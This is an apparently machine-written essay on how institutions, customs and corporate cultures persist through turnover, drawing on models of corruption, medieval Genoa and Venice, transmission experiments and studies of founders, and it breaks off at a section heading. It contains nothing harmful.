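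Suppose employers hire contractors each year, either for a demanding job that requires trust or for a safer, less productive one. 20% of contractors never cheat, 20% always cheat and 60% are opportunists, who cheat when they gain from it. Each year 5% of all contractors leave, and newcomers replace them in the same proportions. An employer considering someone who has cheated before has a 50% chance of finding out. Employers can't tell how long anyone has been in the trade, and they offer the demanding job only to people who are more likely than not to be honest. That job is worth 10 more to a contractor than the safe one. Cheating on either job brings in 3, and the contractors' discount factor, including the chance that they leave, is 0.75.

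This market can settle into either of two states. If the opportunists are honest, so are 88% of contractors with no known offence, and employers trust them. An opportunist who starts cheating gains 3 this year. In each later year, cheating brings in another 3 but costs an average of 5 in lost work. Those later net losses of 2 a year are equivalent to losing 6 today, which outweighs the initial gain, so the opportunist stays honest. If the opportunists all cheat, only 32% of contractors with no known offence are honest. Employers then offer everyone the safe job, so a clean record is worth nothing and the opportunists have no reason to be honest.

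Suppose the honest market has one year of unusually large bribes, and every opportunist takes them. Having lost their clean records, they keep cheating after the bribes return to normal. For the next five years, employers would have good reason to distrust contractors with no known offence, even if every new opportunist were honest. A newcomer can earn about 9.2 in today's terms by cheating during those years, and the trusted work lost afterwards is worth at most 4.7, so the newcomer cheats. This leaves the next year's newcomers in the same position, and distrust continues after everyone who took the original bribes has gone.

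In this example, a crackdown of up to three years wouldn't help, because opportunists would still face at least two more years of distrust afterwards and would go back to cheating. A four-year crackdown could work. Tirole presents a similar result as an example and does not claim that corruption always rises more easily than it falls.

This is a case of hysteresis, in which a system's present state depends on past pressures that have since been removed. In *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, Levin (2009) finds hysteresis in a version of the model where conditions change randomly. A group with a good reputation can keep it when conditions worsen, while better conditions may not help a group with a bad one.

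In Tirole's model, new contractors can't start afresh, because they work alongside contractors with bad records and employers can't reliably tell them apart. Distrust therefore persists through gradual turnover, though replacing every contractor at once would make trust possible again. Tirole contrasts this with the models of Cremer and Kreps, where history doesn't limit the equilibria open to a new generation, so it could in principle start afresh.

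Corruption can also sustain itself through appointments and pay. Tirole notes that corrupt officials have reasons to choose corrupt subordinates, who may share their bribes, and corrupt successors, who won't make them look bad. A government that loses tax revenue to corruption may pay its officials less, which gives them more reason to take bribes.

### Arrangements that nobody can leave alone

People may keep an arrangement going even though all of them dislike it. Tirole models firms that pay bribes for permits because they expect officials to refuse permits without a bribe. Officials refuse because anyone known to have once granted a permit without a bribe will receive fewer bribes later. A firm that stops paying on its own loses its permit.

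The officials can be trapped as well. Tirole cites a 1991 report in *The Economist* that engineers in India's coastal deltas paid up to 40 times their annual salary for a senior post they could expect to hold for two years. An engineer who paid that much would need bribes worth about 20 times the salary each year to break even.

The best-known popular account of such traps is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or who fails to enforce the rule. Every citizen would like the rule to end, but nobody dares to be the first to break it.

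The essay also describes a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the owners use filters, each earns $700, and if none do, each earns nothing. If one owner switches theirs off while the others keep theirs on, that owner earns $999.

These traps call for different remedies. The citizens would all stop at once if they were confident that everyone else would stop too, so a credible announcement might be enough. An announcement wouldn't save the lake, because each owner gains by switching off the filter even when all the others keep theirs on. The owners need continuing enforcement, or a repeated relationship that lets them spot cheating and make it unprofitable. The essay describes the problem vividly, but its more pessimistic passages give little weight to how often people who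 deal with one another repeatedly solve it.

### Institutions that change their own conditions

An equilibrium explains why nobody departs from an arrangement today, but not whether it will still hold in fifty years. Greif and Laitin address this with quasi-parameters, which are features of the situation that members can treat as fixed in the short run but that the institution slowly changes, such as a city's wealth or its people's loyalties. An institution is self-reinforcing if these changes widen the range of conditions in which members want to comply, and self-undermining if they narrow it.

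The merchants show how this works. Let *b* be what each gains every year from mutual honesty compared with mutual cheating, and let *e* be the extra profit from cheating an honest partner. The discount factor must then be at least

*e* / (*b* + *e*)

In the original example, *b* and *e* are both 2, so honest trade requires a discount factor of at least 1/2. Suppose each year of honest trade raises *b* by 0.1. After twenty years *b* is 4, and a discount factor of 1/3 is enough. If higher turnover then cut the merchants' discount factor to 0.4, they would stay honest, though the same cut at the start would have ended honest trade.

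Now suppose honest trade lowers *b* by 0.1 a year, perhaps because it attracts competitors, and the merchants' discount factor is 0.6. If they don't notice the trend, they trade honestly for seven years and stop in the eighth. An observer would see nothing wrong until then. If the merchants foresee the decline, they never cooperate, because they know that honesty must end and reason backwards from that point.

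Greif and Laitin prefer this account to increasing returns because an institution can become more secure while it delivers less. They suggest that public pensions help people live longer and reduce their need for children to support them. With more pensioners and fewer workers, each person can expect less from the scheme, but more voters have a reason to defend it.

Genoa's leading clans formed a self-governing commune around 1096 and ruled it through elected consuls. Each clan held back from seizing power because it feared the others' soldiers. Peace brought trade, which made control of the city more valuable. The clans prepared for a fight by fortifying their neighbourhoods, building networks of clients and teaching their members to avenge insults.

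From 1154, the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, which gave the clans a reason to stay united. Civil wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, and the outside threat fell back to its earlier level. The clans had kept the peace at that level of threat before 1154, but this time they went to war with one another. Greif and Laitin attribute the difference to changes since then, above all in the city's wealth.

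In 1194 the emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a new system. The city hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and judges. He would side against any clan that attacked another. Genoa paid him at the end of his term. A clan that had seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he had an interest in preventing a takeover. The system could survive a change of ruler every year, but it gave the clans no reason to disarm. Families combined into larger alliances under shared surnames, commoners grew rich enough to form their own faction, and the system eventually collapsed.

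**Venice.** Venetian clans had also fought for control, in their case over the office of doge, the head of state. From 1032, the Venetians limited the doge's power through councils, and in 1172 they established that he should never act against his councillors' advice. To choose a new doge, they drew a committee of thirty by lot, then held nine more rounds of lots and delegation. No family could have more than one member on a committee. The city shared the profits of office among all the important clans, so each had a reason to help defeat any clan that tried to take over, and little reason to build up its own forces. As the clans mattered less, the system became easier to maintain.

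The comparison of Genoa before 1154 and after 1164 is the more convincing evidence, since the city faced a similar outside threat in both periods. The comparison between Genoa and Venice is weaker because, as Greif and Laitin acknowledge, Venice probably began with more equal clans and had a series of able leaders, either of which might explain its stability. They also say that their theory needs testing on evidence they didn't use to build it, such as whether clans intermarried more in Venice than in Genoa, as the theory predicts.

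A self-reinforcing arrangement can arise without anyone planning it. Nigeria became independent in 1960 with three regions, each dominated by one ethnic group. After the Eastern Region tried to secede in 1967, the government created separate states for several minorities, possibly to weaken the rebels. Each state received a share of federal oil revenue, which gave other groups a reason to stress their distinctness and demand states of their own. By 1999, Nigeria had 36 states. Greif and Laitin think nobody foresaw this, and that it entrenched the ethnic divisions in Nigerian politics.

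### Does an institution need more than incentives?

Most of the explanations so far rely on incentives and expectations, which Bellanca considers insufficient without shared norms and durable organisation. Bellanca's working paper expresses this as a formula, in which reproduction *R* is the product of the strengths of incentives (*I*), norms (*N*) and organisation (*O*), each between 0 and 1:

*R* = *I* × *N* × *O*

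If any of them is zero, so is *R*. That result isn't evidence for the claim, because Bellanca chose multiplication to represent it. The formula also leaves out part of the theory. It can't explain why missing norms should lead to a different kind of failure from missing incentives, because strengths of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.128 whichever mechanism is weak. When all three strengths are above zero, the formula also allows one mechanism to make up for another, since doubling one and halving another leaves *R* unchanged.

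The Italian cities fit the theory fairly well. Venice had all three mechanisms: shared profits, a growing civic identity and its councils. Genoa under the podestà had an effective office and reasons to keep the peace, but its people were loyal to their clans. Bellanca expects that combination to fail when challenged. In Greif and Laitin's account, however, Genoa's incentives had encouraged those clan loyalties. The mechanisms did affect one another, but incentives may have had the largest effect.

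Corruption is harder to reconcile with the theory. Bellanca expects an arrangement that rests on a single mechanism to break down quickly under even moderate pressure. In Tirole's model, the contractors have no organisation and no shared norm in favour of cheating, yet their corruption outlasts both a complete change of personnel and a short crackdown. This is only a model, and real corruption often has some organisation behind it, such as agreed scales of charges. But if researchers credit every lasting arrangement with all three mechanisms after the fact, no case could count against the theory.

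It is easier to defend the more modest claim that an institution with several supports is harder to bring down. *The Development of Political Institutions* recalls Machiavelli's advice that rulers who persuade their subjects should also be armed, so that they can use force when belief fails. On this view, force is useful because it can replace belief, which is the kind of substitution Bellanca rules out.

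Bellanca suggests testing the theory by checking whether institutions that lack a particular mechanism usually fail in the way the theory predicts when that mechanism is missing. For a fair test, researchers would have to rate each institution on all three mechanisms before they knew how it had fared.

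## How do newcomers learn to act like the people they replace?

Incentives can hold newcomers to a rule only if the newcomers learn what others expect of them. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army spoke to officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) reports that career soldiers taught this custom to the first conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still used it. Conscripts were arriving in large numbers, they came from a society without such forms of address, and they had a better chance than earlier recruits of becoming officers.

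A custom that survives this kind of turnover needs carriers, meaning the people, procedures and documents that pass it on.

### Hiring people who already fit

Newcomers may not have to learn much. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in "The People Make the Place" (1987) that people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations choose applicants who resemble their existing staff, and employees leave if they turn out not to fit. The staff therefore become more alike even if nobody changes their behaviour.

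Suppose half of a firm's recruits like working late and half don't. Each year, 10% of the staff who like it leave, compared with 30% of those who don't, and new recruits fill the vacancies. The share of staff who like working late settles at 75%. If managers also favour applicants who like working late, so that 70% of recruits do, the share settles at about 88%. Hiring and departures alone produce these majorities, though a visitor might conclude that the firm teaches people to work late.

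Law firms provide some evidence that hiring people from similar backgrounds can replace teaching them. Zucker describes a study by the sociologist Pamela Tolbert, who recorded how often firms formally reviewed new associates, whether they ran training programmes and whether they gave scheduled feedback on progress towards partnership. Firms relied less on these methods when more of their recruits came from the same law schools as their older associates. The schools had probably done some of the teaching already, though firms that dislike formal training might also seek out familiar recruits.

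### Routines, offices and written rules

Most organisations also hire people who don't know the job. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that an organisation stores much of its knowledge in routines, regular patterns of action that usually involve several people. Members remember a routine by carrying it out, and each person's part prompts the next person's. A new purchasing clerk may get no training, but warehouse staff ring every afternoon to ask what is coming, and the accountants send back any order without a budget code, so within a few weeks the clerk does roughly what the last one did.

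This kind of teaching depends on gradual turnover. If the clerk, the warehouse staff and the accountants all leave together, nobody is left to prompt their replacements.

Zucker distinguishes simple habits, which people drop when they learn of a better technique, from practices they take for granted, which resist change. People are more likely to take a routine for granted if the organisation has codified it, if it has a long history and if other tasks depend on it. A college, for example, can't easily replace grades with written comments unless graduate schools accept the comments when its students apply.

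An office has the same duties whoever holds it. On a new treasurer's first morning, colleagues bring invoices to sign because they have always brought them to the treasurer. The newcomer learns the job partly from what other people assume the treasurer does.

A different advantage of written rules is that newcomers can go back to the original. If one clerk misreads the manual, the next can still read it correctly, whereas a clerk who learns only from the previous clerk may pass on that person's mistakes.

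But a rule can survive on paper after people stop following it. In an influential 1977 article, which Tolbert and Zucker (1994) discuss in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt some formal structures to look legitimate and that members' daily work may have little to do with them. A company might keep a complaints procedure to satisfy outsiders while its staff settle complaints informally. Tolbert and Zucker doubt that a structure that produces no action should be called "institutionalised". Anyone who judged from the company's rulebook would overestimate how much of its past practice had persisted.

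### Copying other organisations

An organisation that loses a practice may be able to get it back from other organisations. If all of a hospital's accountants resign, the hospital can hire others who learned the same bookkeeping elsewhere. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become similar because they imitate others when unsure what to do, because professions spread common standards, and because governments and other powerful bodies put pressure on them.

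The reform of American city government is one of the best-documented cases. Zucker reports that a city's size and its share of foreign-born residents helped predict whether it adopted civil service rules between 1885 and 1914, but not between 1915 and 1934. Early supporters said they wanted to fight corruption and party bosses, while later ones treated the rules as something any modern city should have. This fits with later cities copying earlier ones, although they may also have responded to local conditions the researchers didn't measure.

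American school administration also became more uniform. Over 40 years, the spread between 48 states in the number of superintendents per district fell from 1.05 to 0.29 times the average. This is weaker evidence of imitation because, as Tolbert and Zucker point out, organisations in similar environments may become alike by depending on the same sources of money and support.

### Why might selection favour organisations that change little?

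Practices can also persist because organisations that abandon them are more likely to close, as the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984. Customers, lenders and employees prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. To do both, an organisation needs settled routines, which also make it hard to change. Reorganising is dangerous because it disrupts the routines that made the organisation reliable. Organisations that survive competition therefore tend to have high structural inertia, meaning that they change their core features more slowly than their surroundings change.

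Suppose 100 firms never reorganise and 100 others often do. Each surviving firm in the first group has a 5% chance of closing each year, known as its hazard rate, and each in the second has a 10% chance. After twenty years, about 36 of the first group and 12 of the second are left. The share of firms that never reorganise has risen from half to three quarters, although no firm has become more rigid.

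Old organisations may therefore look unusually good at preserving their practices partly because those that changed have disappeared. But whether preserving practices helps an organisation survive depends on its environment. Tolbert and Zucker note that organisations tend to keep their existing structures because assessing alternatives is costly, and that this can cause them to fail when new competitors appear.

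### Why is copying not enough?

Selection among organisations can't explain how a practice survives inside one of them. Suppose each newcomer takes over from one departing colleague. If the colleague followed the practice, the newcomer keeps it with probability *c*. If the colleague didn't, the newcomer starts it unprompted with probability *e*. When a share *x* of one generation follows the practice, the share in the next generation is

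*cx* + *e*(1 − *x*)

The share stops changing when losses equal gains, which happens at

*e* / (1 − *c* + *e*)

A practice can become uncommon even when newcomers usually copy it. If 95% of newcomers pick it up from a colleague who follows it, and 1% of those whose colleague doesn't follow it start unprompted, the share of people following it eventually settles at 0.01 / 0.06, or about 17%. If everyone follows the practice at first, 62% still do after ten generations and 41% after twenty. To hold the share at 90% by copying alone, only about one newcomer in 900 could fail to pick the practice up from a colleague who follows it.

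The carriers make a large difference to this result:

- **Recruitment.** Suppose the firm hires from places where the practice is common, so that 20% of newcomers start it even when their predecessor didn't. The long-run share rises from 17% to 80%.
- **Written rules.** Suppose newcomers ignore their predecessors and read a manual, which only 70% of them obey. The share stays at 70% indefinitely. Copying with 95% reliability starts out better but falls below that level after eight generations.
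- **Correction.** Suppose colleagues bring into line one in five of the newcomers who would otherwise not follow the practice. The share settles at 84%. If they correct half of them, it settles at 95%.

Correction can also restore a practice after a disruption. Suppose colleagues correct one lapse in five, but only while most of them follow the practice themselves. If a disruption cuts the share of colleagues who follow it to 60%, the share recovers to 84%. If the disruption cuts it to 40%, correction stops and the share drifts down to 17%.

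Newcomers can correct some errors without anyone's help if they learn from more than one person. If each newcomer watches three colleagues and copies the majority, still with 95% reliability, a practice that everyone follows at first settles at 94% of members. The share stays high because one colleague's lapse no longer passes straight to a successor. Copying the majority corrects random lapses, but it fails if newcomers all tend to make the same error.

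Scholars disagree about whether a lasting practice needs sanctions. Zucker regards their use as a sign of weakness, because it shows that people have attractive alternatives. DiMaggio and Powell (1991), in *The New Institutionalism in Organizational Analysis*, describe a motorist who tips at a roadside restaurant without expecting to return. The waiter has no way to retaliate, but the motorist tips anyway because that is what people do. Other contributors to the same book, including Powell, treat rewards and sanctions as part of any institution. The arithmetic supports this second view in most cases, since few practices are so obvious that only one newcomer in 900 misses them. But gentle correction without any threat may be enough, such as a colleague saying "we usually do it this way".

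### Replacing a group one person at a time

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group could pass on a false belief after everyone who started it had left. They used an optical illusion that Muzafer Sherif explains in *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*. A fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to move because the viewer can see nothing else to locate it by. People can't check how far it moves, so they rely on one another.

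Sherif found that people's estimates converge when they hear each other's. Macmillan's *How Others Influence Our Behavior*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1954 study in which people who returned alone a year later still gave their old group's estimate.

Jacobs and Campbell put confederates, or "plants", into groups of two to four people. The plants said that the light moved 15 to 16 inches (about 40 cm), while people tested without plants estimated about 4 inches (10 cm). The researchers then replaced the members one at a time, beginning with the plants. Estimates fell sharply towards the natural level in every version of the experiment, and adding more plants made little clear difference. But Baum, Richerson and colleagues note in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* that the exaggeration outlasted the last plant by several replacements.

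Jacobs and Campbell suggested that the estimates declined because each newcomer gave a slightly lower one than the people they learned from, since the light didn't seem to move that far. Following the majority doesn't stop the decline, because every newcomer is drawn toward a lower estimate. Forgetting probably doesn't explain it, since people in the 1954 study kept a group's estimate for a year.

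MacNeil and Sherif thought the plants' claim in the earlier experiment had been too hard to believe because their estimates varied by only one inch, while natural estimates varied over about 7. In their own experiment, the plants gave estimates spread over 7 inches, from 9 to 15 inches for a moderately arbitrary norm and from 15 to 21 for an extreme one. Control groups without plants settled at a median of about 4.5 inches.

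The participants were boys of 16 to 19 who didn't know one another. Each group began with three plants and one real participant, and each member called out 30 estimates. A newcomer then replaced one member. MacNeil and Sherif called each such step a generation, but replacing everyone in a group of four takes four steps. The table begins with the first step with no plants left. "In range" means the share of the newest member's estimates that fell within the plants' original range.

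| Step | Moderate norm: in range | Moderate norm: group median | Extreme norm: in range | Extreme norm: group median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 11.2 inches | 55% | 16.5 inches |
| 2 | 82% | 10.5 inches | 23% | 12.5 inches |
| 3 | 60% | 10.2 inches | 15% | 10.5 inches |
| 4 | 70% | 9.5 inches | 5% | 7.7 inches |
| 5 | 40% | 10.0 inches | 1% | 7.5 inches |
| 6 | 29% | 8.2 inches | 0% | 6.5 inches |
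| 7 | 38% | 8.1 inches | 0% | 7.0 inches |
| 8 | 25% | 7.5 inches | 0% | 6.0 inches |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the room at step 4 had ever met a plant. In the moderate groups, 72% of estimates were still in range at that point, so these members had learned the norm only from other participants. In the extreme groups, 5% of estimates were in range.

The gap between the extreme norm's median and the control groups' 4.5 inches also shrank proportionally faster, by an average of about 26% a step, compared with 11% for the moderate norm. Both gaps would have shrunk at the same rate if newcomers had always given their colleagues' estimates the same weight relative to their own impressions. The difference suggests that they gave less weight to estimates they found hard to believe.

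These figures come from only two groups for each norm, so each percentage in the table is based on 60 estimates by two boys. Such a small sample may be why conformity to the moderate norm rose at steps 4 and 7. At step 8 the medians for both norms were still above the controls', but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

A popular story about five monkeys illustrates a similar point, though there is no record that anyone ran the experiment. In the story, the monkeys attack any newcomer who climbs a ladder for bananas, and the attacks continue even after every monkey that was once sprayed with water for climbing has left the cage. The nearest real study, by Gordon Stephenson in 1967, used pairs of rhesus monkeys and blasts of air.

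### Practices with a practical use

Estimating how far a light moves has no consequences for the people doing it, but most practices at work differ in how convenient or profitable they are. In a 1971 study described by MacNeil and Sherif, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan examined convenience with a number game. Three men each chose a number from 0 to 10, without communicating, to make the numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The researchers assigned each group an easy or difficult procedure, replaced the members one at a time and told each newcomer which procedure the group used.

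Groups with difficult procedures had changed to easier ones by the fourth step, despite the instructions to newcomers. Groups with easy procedures kept them for all eleven steps, although other procedures were just as easy. Their persistence is a small example of path dependence without inefficiency, like driving on the left.

Baum and colleagues tested the effect of money. Groups of four students chose together whether to solve a red or a blue anagram. Solving a red one earned each member 10 cents. Solving a blue one earned each member 25 cents, but the group then had to wait one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every 12 minutes, the researchers replaced the longest-serving member.

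An anagram took about a minute to solve, so a group that always chose red could expect to earn about $1.20 per member in 12 minutes. Always choosing blue would earn about $1.50 with a one-minute wait, $1.00 with a two-minute wait and 75 cents with a three-minute wait. Solving times varied, so the better choice was often hard to detect.

All six groups with the three-minute wait strongly preferred red by the fourth step. Groups with the two-minute wait generally preferred red too, though two of them later swung towards blue for a time. Groups with the one-minute wait had only a weak, unstable preference for blue. The payoffs therefore influenced which tradition developed, and the tradition was strongest where the difference in earnings was easiest to see.

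Groups began teaching newcomers almost as soon as the newcomers sat down. They had good reason to, because everyone had to agree before the group could continue earning. Most of what they said was accurate. False statements were about an eighth as common as accurate ones, and bare commands such as "Just choose red" were rarer still. Some groups chose the less popular colour once to show a newcomer what would happen.

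False statements made up 10% of what newcomers heard in sessions with the longer waits and 4% in those with the one-minute wait. Some members, for example, exaggerated the length of the wait. Baum and colleagues suggest that the false statements may have made newcomers comply sooner, but they didn't record whether newcomers resisted. If the suggestion is right, people can add false reasons to a successful practice as they pass it on, and later members will find it harder to notice when the real reason no longer applies.

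The experiment didn't test that possibility, because the payoffs stayed the same throughout each session. If the researchers had removed the wait and a group had kept choosing red, it would have been following a tradition that had lost its purpose. The groups might well have noticed such a change, since they occasionally chose the other colour and would have discovered it then. Discussion also helped groups to change. In sessions with the longer waits, a burst of talk about strategy often came just before or during a switch of colour, though some of these switches reduced the group's earnings.

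Chester Insko and colleagues had used a more elaborate task in the early 1980s. Three groups of four made and traded origami, and the researchers replaced one member of each group about every 20 minutes. According to Baum and colleagues, production increased and members kept giving instructions despite the turnover.

### Does it matter who passes the practice on?

Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the same illusion of a moving light as MacNeil and Sherif, but varied how participants understood their situation instead of what the plants said. Some participants only heard another person's judgement. Others believed that they were working in an organisation, and the rest believed this and learned from someone who held an office in it, with the title of Light Operator.

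Zucker ran separate experiments to test whether participants passed the judgement on uniformly, whether they maintained it and whether they resisted attempts to change it. On all three measures, the judgement was more persistent in the organisation than when it came from an individual, and most so when it came from the holder of an office.

This is good evidence that offices can help pass on practices, because the title gave participants no extra information about the light. The title may have made its holder more credible because participants assumed that a Light Operator knew more than they did, which is often a sensible assumption about people in real offices. Zucker's explanation is that people treat what an office-holder does as an objective fact that anyone in the same position would confirm. Either explanation would allow a practice to persist without rewards or punishments, at least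 when people lose nothing by following it.

### How far do these results apply to real organisations?

Small experiments can separate causes that usually occur together. In a real firm, a practice may outlast its founder because it is profitable, because managers enforce it or because the founder hired like-minded people. Levine, Schilke and colleagues argue in *Primer for Experimental Methods in Organization Theory* that experiments are the best way to tell such causes apart, since researchers can vary one and hold the others constant. They add that a study has to establish cause and effect before it is worth asking whether its results apply elsewhere. The replacement experiments establish cause and effect reasonably well, since the researchers decided exactly when the planted participants left.

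The darkness probably makes newcomers easier to influence than they would be in an office. MacNeil and Sherif compare their task with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people matched lines of clearly different lengths. Participants could see the right answer, and group pressure affected only about 37% of their judgements. But *Scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments* (Dolan, 2023) reports a replication in which group pressure also changed the political opinions that people expressed. Many questions at work, such as how much detail a report needs, are more like judging the light than matching the lines, because a newcomer has little to go on except what colleagues do.

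The light experiments also leave out most of the carriers that organisations have. The participants were strangers who met for a few minutes, had no manual and couldn't dismiss anyone. MacNeil and Sherif acknowledge that their participants had little personal stake in the task. They also acknowledge that political and religious attitudes can last for generations even when they no longer suit people's circumstances, and conclude that psychologists who want to study such persistence must use historians' work or become historians.

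These omissions suggest that the experiments underestimate how long an organisation can preserve an arbitrary practice. But nobody in the dark room was trying to cut costs, win a promotion through reform or avoid tedious work. Goodman and Dean (1982) found in *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change* that workplace reforms often faded after initial success, even though those workplaces had managers, written rules and pay.

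Another difference between the plants and founders is that the plants only called out numbers. A company's founder usually chooses the first employees, decides their jobs and writes the rules that those employees will teach to others.

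## What changes when founders leave?

Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they began, an idea that later research calls imprinting. A founder's rules can last in the same way, but people may follow them because they trust the founder, and a successor doesn't automatically inherit that trust.

The German sociologist Max Weber described in *Economy and Society* (1922) how a movement can outlast a charismatic leader. Followers obey such a leader because they believe the leader has exceptional personal gifts, so the leader's death puts that authority at risk. To keep the movement going, they must turn the authority into something a successor can hold, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma. They may search for a successor by agreed signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama, or accept the leader's own choice or heir.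 They may also attach the authority to an office, so that a priest's blessing counts because the priest is ordained, whatever his character.

In *Survival beyond succession?*, Haveman and Khaire (2004) studied American magazines between 1741 and 1861, some of which promoted religious or political beliefs. They expected founders devoted to a cause to be harder to replace, and found that ideology strongly influenced how a founder's departure affected a magazine's risk of failure.

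The writer Samo Burja argues in *Great Founder Theory* (2020) that a founder has to hand over both power and skill. Power is control of the institution's money, staff and decisions, and skill is the understanding needed to run it well. A founder might leave the company to a loyal deputy who has never made a hard decision, or train an excellent deputy whom the board then passes over. Burja claims that most institutions fail to pass on both. An institution that loses the skill can keep following its founder's procedures, but it can't do anything new. Burja relies on historical examples and doesn't count successions, so "most" is a judgement. His theory predicts that organisations that lose their founders will keep their routines but change less, which can be tested.

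### Founders' blueprints in Silicon Valley

In the mid-1990s, Stanford University researchers interviewed founders and chief executives of young technology firms in Silicon Valley. The typical firm was six years old. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that the interviewers asked founders whether they had started with an organisational "model or blueprint" in mind, and asked current chief executives about the present. The answers differed on what would keep employees at the firm, how to select them and how to control their work. Five combinations of these answers were common. The last column of the table shows how many firms had a chief executive who described the same type of blueprint as the founder. It counts firms that differed from a type in only one respect as belonging to that type.

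| Blueprint | What keeps employees | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Firms that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Cultural fit | Colleagues and culture | 71% of 21 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 67% of 9 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 53% of 15 |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 52% of 50 |
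| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 40% of 10 |

The order in the table is uncertain because most of the groups are small. *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (1996), which covers the project's first 100 firms, lists commitment among the less stable blueprints. The evidence is clearer that founders' plans often changed early, since only 44% of the firms in the main 2001 analysis still matched their founder's blueprint in all three respects.

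Blueprints changed more often in firms that had replaced their founder. Where a founder was still chief executive, 57% of firms had kept the whole blueprint and 12% had changed at least two parts of it. Where someone else was chief executive, 23% had kept it all and 40% had changed at least two parts. The founder's departure may not have caused these changes, because investors often replace a founder when they want the firm to change.

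Firms that changed their blueprint tended to lose more staff. Baron and colleagues used turnover figures from 101 firms, and their simplest estimate implies that about 7% of staff left each year if the blueprint stayed the same and about 21% if all three parts changed. The paper reports a difference of only 4 percentage points because it squares the difference between two square roots, when it should square each root before subtracting. At those rates, about two thirds of the original staff would remain after six years if the blueprint stayed the same, and about a quarter if all three parts changed. The extra departures seemed to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees, who would otherwise have taught newcomers the old ways. The researchers couldn't date the changes, so some firms may have changed their blueprint because staff were already leaving.

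*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) later compared the effect of changing the blueprint with that of hiring a chief executive from outside. The researchers reasoned from Weber that a modern organisation depends more on its underlying principles than on any one person. They followed 154 of the firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the hazard of failure, while hiring an outsider had no appreciable effect. The second result is weak evidence because only 18 firms had hired an outsider and kept the blueprint, and the estimate is compatible with a risk several times higher or lower.

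Among 42 firms that later went public, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly if the firm had changed its blueprint without hiring an outsider, and about 3% more slowly if it had changed its blueprint and hired one. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the leaders who made the original promises break them.

These results support Weber's view that principles can matter more than the person who introduced them, but they don't prove it, because firms in hidden trouble may have been more likely both to change their blueprint and to fail. If changing the blueprint did cause failures, the selection process that Hannan and Freeman described would also make the surviving firms look more faithful to their founders than the full group had been.

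### How much does a firm's culture owe to its founder?

In *Set in Stone* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues measured the culture of 6,917 listed companies between 2002 and 2021, using transcripts of the calls in which executives answer investors' questions about results. They used machine learning to find words related to innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, then added the five scores to get a culture score. The highest-scoring quarter of companies averaged 23.0 and the lowest-scoring quarter 8.8. Ten years later the same groups averaged 20.1 and 12.0, so 57% of the gap remained.

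Their best-known finding is that fixed differences between firms account for 86% of the variation in culture that the statistical model could explain, and differences between chief executives account for 13%. Fixed differences, or fixed effects, are the parts of firms' scores that stayed the same throughout the period. The split is partly arbitrary, and when each is modelled alone, firm effects explain 61% of all the variation and chief executive effects explain 60%.

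Firm effects and chief executive effects are hard to separate because most chief executives in the data led only one firm. If one company scores 20 and another scores 10, and each has had only one chief executive, the difference could come from the companies or from the people leading them. Executives who change firms help to separate the two effects, and the researchers found 117 who had led at least two. In a sample built around the 122 firms where these executives had worked, firm effects accounted for 95% of the explained variation and chief executive effects for 1%. This is better evidence that culture belongs to the firm.

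A strong firm fixed effect doesn't show that culture comes from the founder. The effect includes anything that stayed constant from 2002 to 2021, such as the firm's location, its line of business or the results of a reform in the 1980s. If a company founded in 1900 had abandoned its founder's values in 1980 and stayed the same since, it would have a strong fixed effect that didn't come from the founder.

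Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether a firm's early culture predicts its later culture. A firm that scored one standard deviation higher when it went public later scored 0.45 standard deviations higher, other things being equal. The relationship held when the researchers left out years in which a founder was known to be chief executive or on the board, though in that test it faded somewhat over time. But half of the firms with known founding dates were more than nine years old when they went public. Many of the Stanford firms had changed their blueprint before that age, so the lasting culture may be the one a firm has settled into by the time it goes public. The researchers also had founders' names only for companies that had at some point been in the S&P 1500, a US share index, so they may have missed some founders who were still involved.

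Changes of chief executive come closer to testing what happens when a founder is removed. After 1,496 departures through retirement, illness or death, average culture scores barely changed. After 410 departures linked to poor performance, scores shifted for two years, then moved back towards their earlier level in the third. That return suggests something was restoring the culture, though an average can hide firms whose scores moved in opposite directions.

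The choice of successors may help preserve a firm's culture. Firms tended to appoint chief executives whose values seemed to match their culture, and those who differed sharply from their predecessors were more likely to leave within three years. The researchers inferred these values from the countries where executives' surnames were common, which is a crude measure. Their main finding, that differences in culture last, doesn't depend on surnames or on what executives say to investors, since it also appeared in employees' online reviews of 3,010 firms.

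### What happens when a founder dies

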